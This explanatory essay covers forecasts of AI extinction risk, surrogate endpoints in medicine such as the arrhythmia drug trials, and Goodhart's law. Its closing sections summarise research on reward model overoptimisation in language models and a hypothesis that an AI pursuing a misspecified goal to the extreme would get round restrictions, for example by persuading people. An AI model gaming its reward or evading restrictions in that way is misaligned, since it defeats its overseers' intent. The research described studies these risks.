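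This is not strong evidence that skill is irrelevant, because many of the 38 questions do little to separate skill from luck. They concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The result does mean that nobody can yet settle the dispute by picking the forecasters with the best record.

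On the AI questions, experts did better than superforecasters, but this is weak evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are better. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters only 9.7%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The four results had much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. People can also expect fast progress without expecting extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, so the early results could not test the forecasts that set them apart.

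The same difficulty affects newer panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgments from 272 specialists by the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, see how the others answered, and revise their own. The report warns that specialists may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters, meaning that events they call 10% likely may not happen 10% of the time. The tournament's results ease that concern somewhat for short-run questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaced the human panel with language models, whose estimates were accurate on quantities that researchers could check. The models' answers varied most for distant events, but the spread only partly indicated how uncertain the answers were. Because panels of language models cost less, people can update a risk model more often, but they still lack the outcomes needed to check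 the estimates.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these estimates. No past event resembles extinction caused by AI, so forecasters can't estimate its risk the way an insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from similar drivers. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and a record of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

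The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds (such as "1 in 1,000") gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to this, but a much smaller effect would still exceed the difference between 3% and 0.38%.

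Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show who is good at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too, except that they never give less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score under a standard scoring rule.

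The number of questions needed depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores can differ only on events below 1%, and roughly 110,000 questions are enough. If the organisers ask only about events below 1%, about 1,100 are enough, because the cautious forecaster expects at least 11 of them to happen and only five or six will. So a tournament designed for this could detect someone who overestimates risks of this size. The argument is stronger for much smaller risks. By the rule of three, rejecting a forecaster's figure of 1 in 100,000 as too high would take about 300,000 questions about events other than human extinction, none of which happened.

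Narayanan and Kapoor think reciprocal scoring has the same problem. Once organisers publish the medians from one tournament, forecasters in the next can start from those figures and adjust them slightly, so the estimates would converge without any new evidence. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

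A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and policies should also make sense if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but does not make the risk any smaller. Their argument is strongest against quoting a single probability to justify an expensive policy. It is weaker when a government is choosing between two precautions and the same one is better whether the risk is 3% or 0.38%.

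The two camps also agree more on practical questions than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of well-defined near-term milestones, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock advise policymakers to rely mainly on short-run forecasts and to be wary of very long-run ones.

### Whether there is a single probability to find

A more radical objection, published in 2026, would apply even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. It depends on whether a probability is *canonical*, meaning that all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value once the evidence is taken into account. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because further observations of its orbit bring everyone to nearly the same number. According to the objection, unprecedented catastrophes have no canonical probability, because rival theories can predict everything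 seen so far equally well.

Suppose an alarming theory puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and a reassuring one puts it at 1%. An observer who is 90% confident in the alarming theory estimates the risk at 45%, and one who is 10% confident in it estimates 6%. If both theories predict that the next ten years will pass quietly, then ten quiet years leave the estimates at 45% and 6%. More evidence of the same kind would never bring their estimates closer.

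One reply to the objection is that a civilisation that had never seen an impact could still work out what would happen if a moon-sized object were heading for its planet. Defenders of the objection can answer that its astronomers would agree on the physics, whereas people who disagree about AI are arguing about which mechanisms matter. Another reply is that the world is full of relevant evidence about algorithms, economics and politics. That evidence can settle the matter only if the rival theories lead to different predictions about it, which has to be checked case by case. The objection depends on the assumption that the predictions are mostly the same. The tournament gives some reason to doubt this for AI progress, since experts and superforecasters had quite different expectations.

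The objection is also partly about definitions. Some writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite observation can show that a loss is permanent. People who use that definition may be giving probabilities for different events. This part seems easier to fix. Defining the catastrophe as a fall in the human population below 5,000 before 2100 is narrower, but it specifies a number and a date.

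The proposed remedy for the main problem is to find precursors to which the rival theories assign different probabilities, and to agree in advance what each result would mean. Suppose both observers accept that a warning event has an 80% chance of happening within ten years if the alarming theory is true, and a 20% chance if the reassuring theory is true. If none of five independent events of this kind happens in that time, the observers' estimates fall from 45% and 6% to 1.4% and 1.0%.

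The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a similar, earlier project from 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap.

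One of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, on average, when it resolves in 2030. Part of the reason may be that the groups disagree mostly about timing. Both gave powerful AI roughly a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and few events before 2030 could show which date is closer to the truth.

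## Testing whether a change in the proxy carries over to the outcome

An event can help predict a catastrophe even if preventing the event would not make the catastrophe less likely. Anyone who wants to reduce a risk, not just predict it, needs a proxy whose improvements carry over to the outcome. Medicine has the most developed tests for this. Regulators often approve drugs based on their effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and some of those drugs have killed patients.

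### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and people who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths.

The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and first checked whether one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) suppressed the extra beats. A drug did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only those patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the proxy in everyone who took part.

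After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. *Final report CAST study* (Journal Watch, 1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. One possible reason is that the drugs, which slow the electrical signals that cross the heart, let a signal circle back and start a fatal rhythm (Lane and Tinker, 2017, *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*).

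*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier, smaller trial of another anti-arrhythmic drug, lorcainide, in which nine of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, compared with one of 47 on placebo. The researchers still reported that the drug worked. They relied on heart recordings from the sixth week, which could not include anyone who had died and which showed severe arrhythmias in 2 of 24 patients on lorcainide, against 13 of 34 on placebo.

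Blood pressure is a much better proxy. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which the risk of stroke fell in proportion to the fall in systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* estimates that a 10-point reduction lowers the number of major cardiovascular events by about 20%. Before the trials, the evidence for both proxies was that people with worse readings died sooner.

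### Correlation and Prentice's criteria

A proxy can correlate with an outcome even if changing the proxy wouldn't change the outcome. For example, a scarred heart can cause both extra beats and sudden death. A drug that suppresses the extra beats doesn't remove the scar, so the patient may still be at risk of sudden death.

A drug can also do harm by a route that the proxy doesn't measure. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives the example of diethylstilbestrol, a hormone drug for prostate cancer. High doses shrank tumours and slowed the disease, but patients lived longer on a low dose or a placebo, almost certainly because the drug damages the heart. A proxy can also miss a benefit. Interferon gamma prevented many serious infections in people with a rare immune disorder, but did not change the laboratory markers that doctors had expected it to improve.

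In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. The treatment must affect both the proxy and the outcome, the two must go together, and the proxy must capture the whole effect of the treatment:

P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy).

In other words, once doctors know a patient's reading, they can't predict the patient's outcome any better by learning whether the patient took the drug. If blood pressure met this condition for strokes, two otherwise similar patients with a reading of 130 would have the same risk of stroke, even if only one of them needed a drug to reach that reading.

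*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) reviews the problems with this test. Few real proxies can capture an intervention's whole effect on the outcome. The test can identify a bad proxy but can never prove that a proxy is good, because failing to find a remaining effect doesn't show that there is none. It also ignores common causes of the proxy and the outcome.

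Comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same reading can mislead, even in a randomised trial. Randomisation makes the two groups alike as a whole, but patients with the same reading may still differ between groups. For example, a patient who needs a drug to reach a blood pressure of 130 may have stiffer arteries than one who has that pressure without it. Wolfson and Henn (2014), in *Hard, harder, hardest*, show that data from a single trial often can't resolve this problem without strong, untestable assumptions.

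In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin relaxed Prentice's condition by asking what share of a treatment's effect on the outcome the proxy explains. Suppose a drug prevents ten deaths per thousand patients overall, but only two per thousand when researchers compare patients with the same proxy reading. The proxy then explains 80% of the effect. If the drug instead adds three deaths per thousand among patients with the same reading, the share comes to 130%, which is impossible for a proportion. The estimate is also very uncertain unless the drug's effect on the outcome is more than about four times its standard error.

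### The surrogate paradox

A *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment improves the proxy and a better proxy is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia introduced the term in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). Suppose a trial gives a heart drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000.

| Heartbeat | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on the drug |
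|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 of 500 (2%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
| Irregular | 50 of 500 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All patients | 60 of 1,000 | 92 of 1,000 |

The drug raises the share of patients with a steady heartbeat from 50% to 90%. In both groups, patients with a steady heartbeat are less likely to die. A doctor who applied the placebo group's death rates to the drug group's readings would expect 28 deaths (900 × 2% + 100 × 10%), less than half the number on placebo, but 92 patients on the drug die.

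Checking Prentice's condition would reveal this drug's harm, because the drug quadruples the death rate among patients with a steady heartbeat. But a drug can do harm even when the proxy meets the condition exactly. Suppose a blood test gives a score of 0, 1 or 2, and the risk of death at those scores is 20%, 5% and 4%, whether or not the patient takes the drug.

| Score | Risk of death | Patients on placebo | Patients on the drug |
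|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 5% | 800 | 100 |
| 2 | 4% | 100 | 700 |

The drug raises the average score from 1.0 to 1.5, and a higher score is always safer, but deaths rise from 64 to 73. Most patients move from 1 to 2, which barely lowers their risk, while a hundred more patients score 0, where the risk is far higher. Neither example requires anyone to game the measure.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the risk of a paradox. MacCormick and colleagues recommend them because answering them requires spelling out how the proxy, the treatment and the outcome are connected.

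- Could the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the proxy?
- Could a common cause explain why the proxy and the outcome go together?
- Could the treatment improve the proxy mainly in people for whom the proxy makes little difference to the outcome?

If all three answers are "probably not," more confidence is justified. A "yes" doesn't prove that the proxy will fail, since the harm may be smaller than the benefit.

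### Comparing effects across many trials

With enough trials, researchers can test more directly whether a change in the proxy carries over to the outcome. They calculate each treatment's effect on both, and check whether the treatments that improved the proxy more also improved the outcome more. Because each trial assigned treatments at random, conditions patients already had, such as a scarred heart or stiff arteries, can't produce these effects by themselves.

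*Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in stroke across 18 trials with nearly 100,000 patients in total. Differences in how far the drugs lowered systolic pressure accounted for 41% of the variation in stroke reduction between trials, and differences for diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading) accounted for 64%. These percentages are modest, given that many researchers consider blood pressure the best surrogate endpoint in medicine.

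Lassere and colleagues also calculated the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the proxy that allows a confident prediction of some improvement in the outcome. For strokes, the threshold was 7.1 points of systolic pressure or 2.4 points of diastolic pressure. If a new drug lowers systolic pressure by four points more than a placebo does, it may well prevent strokes, but the reduction is too small to predict that with confidence.

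Repeating the analysis for deaths from all causes produced no threshold. For cardiovascular deaths, the systolic threshold was nearly 25 points, a larger reduction than most drugs achieve. So a proxy can pass the test for one outcome and fail it for a more serious one that has many of the same causes.

Trial-level validation covers only the kinds of treatment in the trials. Ellenberg warned that a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another that acts on the disease differently. A strong relationship across past trials also doesn't rule out a surrogate paradox in the next one, where the treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

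### How far a new setting may depart from the old

Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, ask how much the relationship between proxy and outcome would have to change between studies before a treatment that improves the proxy did harm. They use an old study that measured both the proxy and the outcome, and a new one that measured only the proxy. From the old study they estimate two curves relating the proxy to the outcome, one for treated patients and one for untreated patients. They then bend both curves at random several hundred times, each time estimating the treatment's effect on the outcome for the new patients, and derive three resilience measures from the results.

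- The *resilience probability* is the share of the bent curves under which the treatment does harm. Despite the name, a low value is good.
- The *resilience bound* is a low percentile of the calculated effects. With the usual setting, 90% of the effects are better than the bound.
- The *resilience set* contains all the amounts of bending for which the bound stays at zero or above.

For example, suppose the old curves predict a benefit of 2 points, and bending them changes the prediction by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If s is 1, the chance of harm is about 2%. If s is 2, it is 16%, and if s is 4, it is 31%. The resilience bound is

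2 − 1.28 × s,

which falls below zero once s exceeds about 1.56. The relationship in the new setting could therefore depart from the old one by up to that much before the chance of harm passed 10%.

Hsiao and colleagues applied the method to two trials of HIV drugs. The proxy was the change in the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The treatment did harm under only 1.4% of the bent curves. But they chose how much to bend the curves, and bending them much more would have pushed the bound below zero. How much bending is realistic can't be determined from a single old study.

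*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates the amount from how much the curves varied between several old studies. Hsiao and Parast tried this on a comparison of two schizophrenia drugs, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study and using a short symptom scale as a proxy for a longer one. They set aside two psychiatrists. The estimated chance of harm was 15% for the one whose patients seemed to do better on the new drug by the short scale but worse by the long one, and 2% for the one whose patients did better by both. The order is right, but the standard errors were 35 and 31 percentage points, so it could easily be luck.

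The estimate also depends on the type of curve used. In one simulation where the true chance of harm was 8%, the method gave 8% with flexible curves and 84% with straight lines. Variation between old studies shows only how much the relationship has changed in the past, which may be a poor guide if the new setting differs in a way that none of the old ones did.

### Combining several short-run measures

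*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-run proxies into one prediction of a long-run outcome. This requires an experiment that shows how a treatment changes the proxies, and separate records that show how the proxies relate to the outcome.

Suppose school records show that each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing high school, and each extra point in reading with 0.3. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on graduation is

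0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 percentage points.

The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold. Treated and untreated people in the experiment must be comparable, which randomisation ensures. The short-run measures must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, as Prentice required. And the relationship between these measures and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the records.

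Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme at four sites in California. They hid the long-run results for one site, Riverside, and hid who had received the training at the other three. They could still predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years fairly accurately from six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement.

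In real use, the experiment contains no long-run outcomes. If the records also don't show who received the treatment, no data can test whether the measures capture the whole effect. For example, smaller classes might also improve children's persistence or social skills, which test scores don't fully measure. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have worked in several studies of the same kind of programme.

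Common causes are a problem here too, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, motivated people may both find work early and keep it, so early employment strongly predicts later employment. A programme that pushes unmotivated people into short-lived jobs would then look far more effective than it is. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for hidden causes of this kind, but researchers still need data on long-run outcomes from somewhere.

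Technology companies can check an index more often. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared an index's predictions with two-month results in 200 experiments at Netflix. If managers had launched every change for which the index showed a significant improvement, the two-month results would have supported 79% of the launches, but the managers would have missed 35% of the changes those results supported. That accuracy is useful to a company that runs hundreds of experiments and can reverse a bad decision.

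### When nobody has seen the outcome

All of these tests rely on observed outcomes. An unprecedented catastrophe has none, so nobody can estimate its surrogate threshold effect or weight the measures in an index. Wolfson and Henn advise researchers whose data can't settle the value of a surrogate to turn to laboratory experiments and studies of mechanism. For catastrophes, the three main substitutes are milder outcomes, neighbouring systems and evidence about mechanism.

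A milder outcome of the same kind may be common enough to count. Regulators can't measure whether a new maintenance rule prevents meltdowns, but with enough plants and years they could measure whether it reduces precursors. That would leave open whether the rule also prevents the severe event, and medicine gives two reasons for caution. Blood pressure has a clear threshold for strokes and none for deaths from all causes. In the arrhythmia trial, fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, while deaths were more than twice as common on the drugs. An investigator who had counted only the milder events would have found no sign of danger. (Part of the reason may be that patients who died could not go on to have them.)

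Drug companies use neighbouring systems to assess the risk of torsade de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal heart rhythm that even medicines for minor complaints can cause. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none develops the rhythm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, which would be disastrous for a drug with millions of users. So companies test whether the drug blocks a particular potassium channel in cells and whether, in animals and people, it lengthens the QT interval (the time the heart's lower chambers take to activate and recover electrically). Lane and Tinker report that these tests have kept dangerous drugs off the market but may also have led companies to abandon safe ones. A proposed replacement would test a drug's effects on several channels and use computer models and heart cells grown from stem cells, although those cells behave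 more like fetal heart cells than adult ones.

Researchers can at least check these proxies against older drugs that have caused the rhythm. MacCormick and colleagues, who study the retina as a substitute for the brain in severe malaria, can also compare signs in the eye with deaths. For a catastrophe that has never happened, evidence from a neighbouring system does not prove that the two systems are alike in the way that matters. A resilience calculation can show how different the systems would have to be to reverse the conclusion, but someone still has to judge how different they are.

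Evidence about mechanism, whether from theory or from experiments on parts of a system, can show how changing the proxy could change the outcome, but it can't show that the intervention does no harm in other ways. Doctors had a plausible mechanism for the arrhythmia drugs, since extra beats can trigger ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, but they didn't know enough about the drugs' other effects. Learning how encainide and flecainide might have killed people didn't prevent the next failure. Those drugs mainly block sodium channels, whereas d-sotalol acts on a potassium channel, and in a later trial 5.0% of patients on d-sotalol died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

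Philosophers of medicine often use the arrhythmia drugs to argue that doctors should trust statistics from trials over reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a dissent by Bennett Holman, who argues that drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case doesn't settle which kind of evidence is better. Either way, people who study unprecedented catastrophes can't use trials in place of reasoning about mechanisms. Such reasoning is stronger for an action with few other effects, such as an asteroid survey, than for a change in how people run a reactor, which has many effects, some of them unintended.

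VanderWeele's questions are useful here because people can ask them without data on the outcome, although people who ask them may still overlook a route to harm. For example, a regulator might want to require more frequent tests of emergency generators and use the share of tests that succeed as a proxy for safety.

- The tests could do harm directly, because each one wears the engine and may take it out of service for a few hours.
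- Careful management could be the common cause of reliable generators and few accidents. An order to test generators would not make managers more careful about anything else.
- The rule could improve generators mainly at inland plants, while most of the danger is at coastal plants where a flood would disable even a perfect generator.

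## What happens when people aim at the proxy

If a regulator rewards nuclear plants for the share of generator tests they pass, managers have a reason to warm up each engine before its test. The pass rate may then rise without any generator becoming more reliable, even if pass rates and reliability had risen and fallen together for years. This tendency is known as Goodhart's law, after an economist who saw it in British monetary policy.

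Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 and found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people in Britain held, their incomes and interest rates. In his memoir *Whither Now?* he recalls that the Bank used this work as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending, since it could apparently control the money supply through interest rates instead. The policy changed in 1971. Lending and £M3, the Bank's preferred broad measure of money, soon grew far faster than his equation implied, and the equation broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart thinks this was largely because the new policy encouraged banks to compete for deposits. They offered such high rates that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and redepositing it. The relationship for a narrower measure, M1, stayed stable.

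Similar equations failed in most developed countries around that time, and the equation for the central bank's preferred measure almost always failed worst. Goodhart turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia, writing that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

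### Four ways the link can break

Neither wording explains why the link breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

- *Selection on noise.* The highest scores are partly lucky errors, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get tall players but not the best ones.
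- *Leaving the observed range.* Wind speed rises with height in a regular way near the ground, but the relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.
- *Acting on a non-cause.* If informative answers also tend to be longer, rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out.
- *Gaming.* In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

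Gaming is the only one of these failures that requires someone to have different aims from the person who set the measure. The others can happen even when people share those aims, as with the doctors who prescribed the arrhythmia drugs to save lives.

### Selecting for value and selecting for error

Selection on noise is the easiest of the four to calculate. Suppose a safety agency ranks proposals by their estimated benefit. Let V be a proposal's true benefit compared with the average proposal, and let X be the error in the estimate, which is independent of V. The score is M = V + X.

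If V and X both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances a and b, the probability that a proposal with score m has true benefit v is proportional to

exp(−v²/2a − (m − v)²/2b).

This is another bell curve in v, and its peak gives the average benefit:

E[V | M = m] = m × a/(a + b).

When a and b are equal, a proposal that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The agency should expect its top-scoring proposals to be worth less than their scores, but a proposal that scores 8 is still worth twice as much, on average, as one that scores 4.

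The error could instead have a heavy tail, with a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², while everything else stays the same. Both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1, as does the true benefit, so the score's correlation with the benefit is 0.71 in both cases.

| Score | Average benefit, bell-curve error | Average benefit, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
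| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

The heavy-tailed error does no damage up to a score of 3, but above that, higher scores go with lower benefits. If benefit and error both follow bell curves, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to come from a benefit of 5 and an error of 5 than from a benefit of 0 and an error of 10. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, the second combination is about 18,000 times more likely than the first.

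The difference appears when the agency has many proposals to choose from. Among 5,000 proposals with bell-curve errors, the highest score would be around 5.2, and the top-scoring proposal would be worth about 2.6. With heavy-tailed errors, the highest score would probably be above 10, and the top-scoring proposal would be worth about 0.4 or less. An agency that had only checked the correlation on ordinary proposals would have no warning of this.

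Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. If the error is independent of the value and its tail is thinner than any exponential curve, then selecting harder raises the expected value without limit, as long as the value has no ceiling. If the error is heavy-tailed and the value's tail is sufficiently thinner, the expected value eventually falls back to what it would be with no selection. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that preceded the paper, objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up back where you started is not very bad. The objection is fair for a safety agency, which would have wasted its budget but left the public no worse off than if it had picked proposals at random.

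In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If the proxy and the goal have correlation ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is not universal, because when the goal also has a heavy tail, selection may become counterproductive only at much smaller shares. In one of their examples, this happened at about the top one in four million, where the rule would have given one in 256.

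### When the worst options have the largest errors

It is convenient to assume that error is independent of value, but this is usually wrong. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which reducing the error lowers the expected value of a high-scoring option. If the true value V has standard deviation 1 and the error X is an independent bell curve with standard deviation 2, an option that scores 20 has an expected value of 4. Suppose the error is then removed for every option whose value is above 1 or below −1. A score of 20 now almost certainly comes from an option with a value between −1 and 1 and a huge error, because a true value of 20 is vastly less likely. The expected value is therefore at most about 1.

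Safety scores may well have errors of this kind, because the managers of a dangerous plant have the most to hide. Let c be the covariance between value and error, which is negative if worse plants get more flattering scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that for bell curves the fraction a/(a + b) becomes

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 4, the fraction is 0.2 if error and value are independent. It falls to zero at c = −1 and to −0.25 at c = −1.5, which means the plants with the best scores are the most dangerous. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the value is lowest. Selecting harder then drives the expected value down to its minimum.

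El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user. Their measure of satisfaction underestimated how far people's tastes shift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099, but its true satisfaction was 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

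Real language models may have a similar problem. Developers often train them with a *reward model*, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails, which on its own would suggest that optimizing harder for the scores is safe. But Gao and colleagues had found that training against small reward models eventually makes replies worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the reward model's errors depend on the reply's true quality. So checking the tail is worthwhile, but it does not settle whether a proxy is safe to aim at.

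### A catastrophic proxy that passes the test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparing a proxy with the true value on many sample cases can never exclude every dangerous proxy, even if we accept a proxy only when the two nearly always agree.

In the model, each state of the world is a point in a bounded space and has a true value from 0 to 1 that varies continuously. A proxy passes if, on a randomly sampled state, the chance that it differs from the true value by more than α is less than β. By the theorem, for any true value function and any α and β above zero, some proxy passes and is still catastrophic, meaning that as an agent optimises it with ever more power, the expected true value falls to the lowest level possible.

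The proxy in the proof is a copy of the true value function with a thin spike added at the worst state. Suppose states are numbers between 0 and 1, and each state's true value is the number itself. The proxy is 0.99 times the number, except in a sliver next to 0 that covers a millionth of all states, where it jumps above 0.99 and peaks at 1. Testers would need to sample about three million random states for a 95% chance of hitting the sliver. An agent that picks the state with the highest proxy value from 1,000 random states will almost certainly get a true value above 0.99, but if it picks from ten million, it will almost certainly choose a state in the sliver, with a true value near zero.

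The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on agreement in sampled cases, however strict the thresholds. It doesn't establish how likely training or design is to produce such a proxy, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They describe their spike as unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well behaved. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely each proxy is to arise, which depends on how people make it. A neural network with billions of adjustable parameters might contain a hidden spike, while a regulator's three-term formula is too simple to hide one.

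Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider a much stronger hypothesis, which they call the extinction-level Goodhart's law. It holds that pursuing virtually any specified goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask how anyone could find out. No one could safely test it directly, and even indirect evidence may require building powerful AI systems, which would raise the risk of extinction if the hypothesis is true.

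The remaining option is to study the hypothesis with a theoretical model. The usual argument for the hypothesis is that people cannot specify their values exactly, almost anything can serve as raw material for a misspecified goal, humans depend on the environment such a goal would disrupt, and a powerful enough agent could get round any restriction. A model that tests this argument must include the features the argument relies on, just as a model used to judge whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves must include that movement. It must therefore let the agent take apart nearly everything, include extinction as a possible outcome, and treat "human" and "happy" as things made of smaller parts instead of built-in labels. It must also contain some way round restrictions, such as people whom the agent can persuade. Each requirement makes the model harder to solve, and a model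 that meets them all may be too difficult to analyse rigorously.

Kovarik and colleagues accept that researchers might be able to split the question into smaller ones that simple models can answer. A weakness of the current hypothesis is that it covers only extreme optimisation, so finding that weaker optimisation is harmless would not count against it. A version that stated how much optimisation is dangerous would be easier to refute.

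### Value at risk

Banks have used a proxy that left out the worst outcomes. *Value at risk* is the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. According to the textbook chapter *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book*, international rules long used value at risk, measured over ten days at 99% confidence, to set the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. If a bank's value at risk is £10 million by this measure, the bank has a 1% chance of losing more than that in ten days, but the figure doesn't reflect how much more it could lose.

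Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash. In any ten days there is a 99.1% chance of gaining £1 million and a 0.9% chance of losing £1 billion. The trade loses £8 million on average, yet its value at risk at the 99% level is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. It would still be zero if the trader sold ten times as much. A trader with a limit on value at risk therefore has a reason to move losses into the worst 1% of outcomes, which the measure leaves out.

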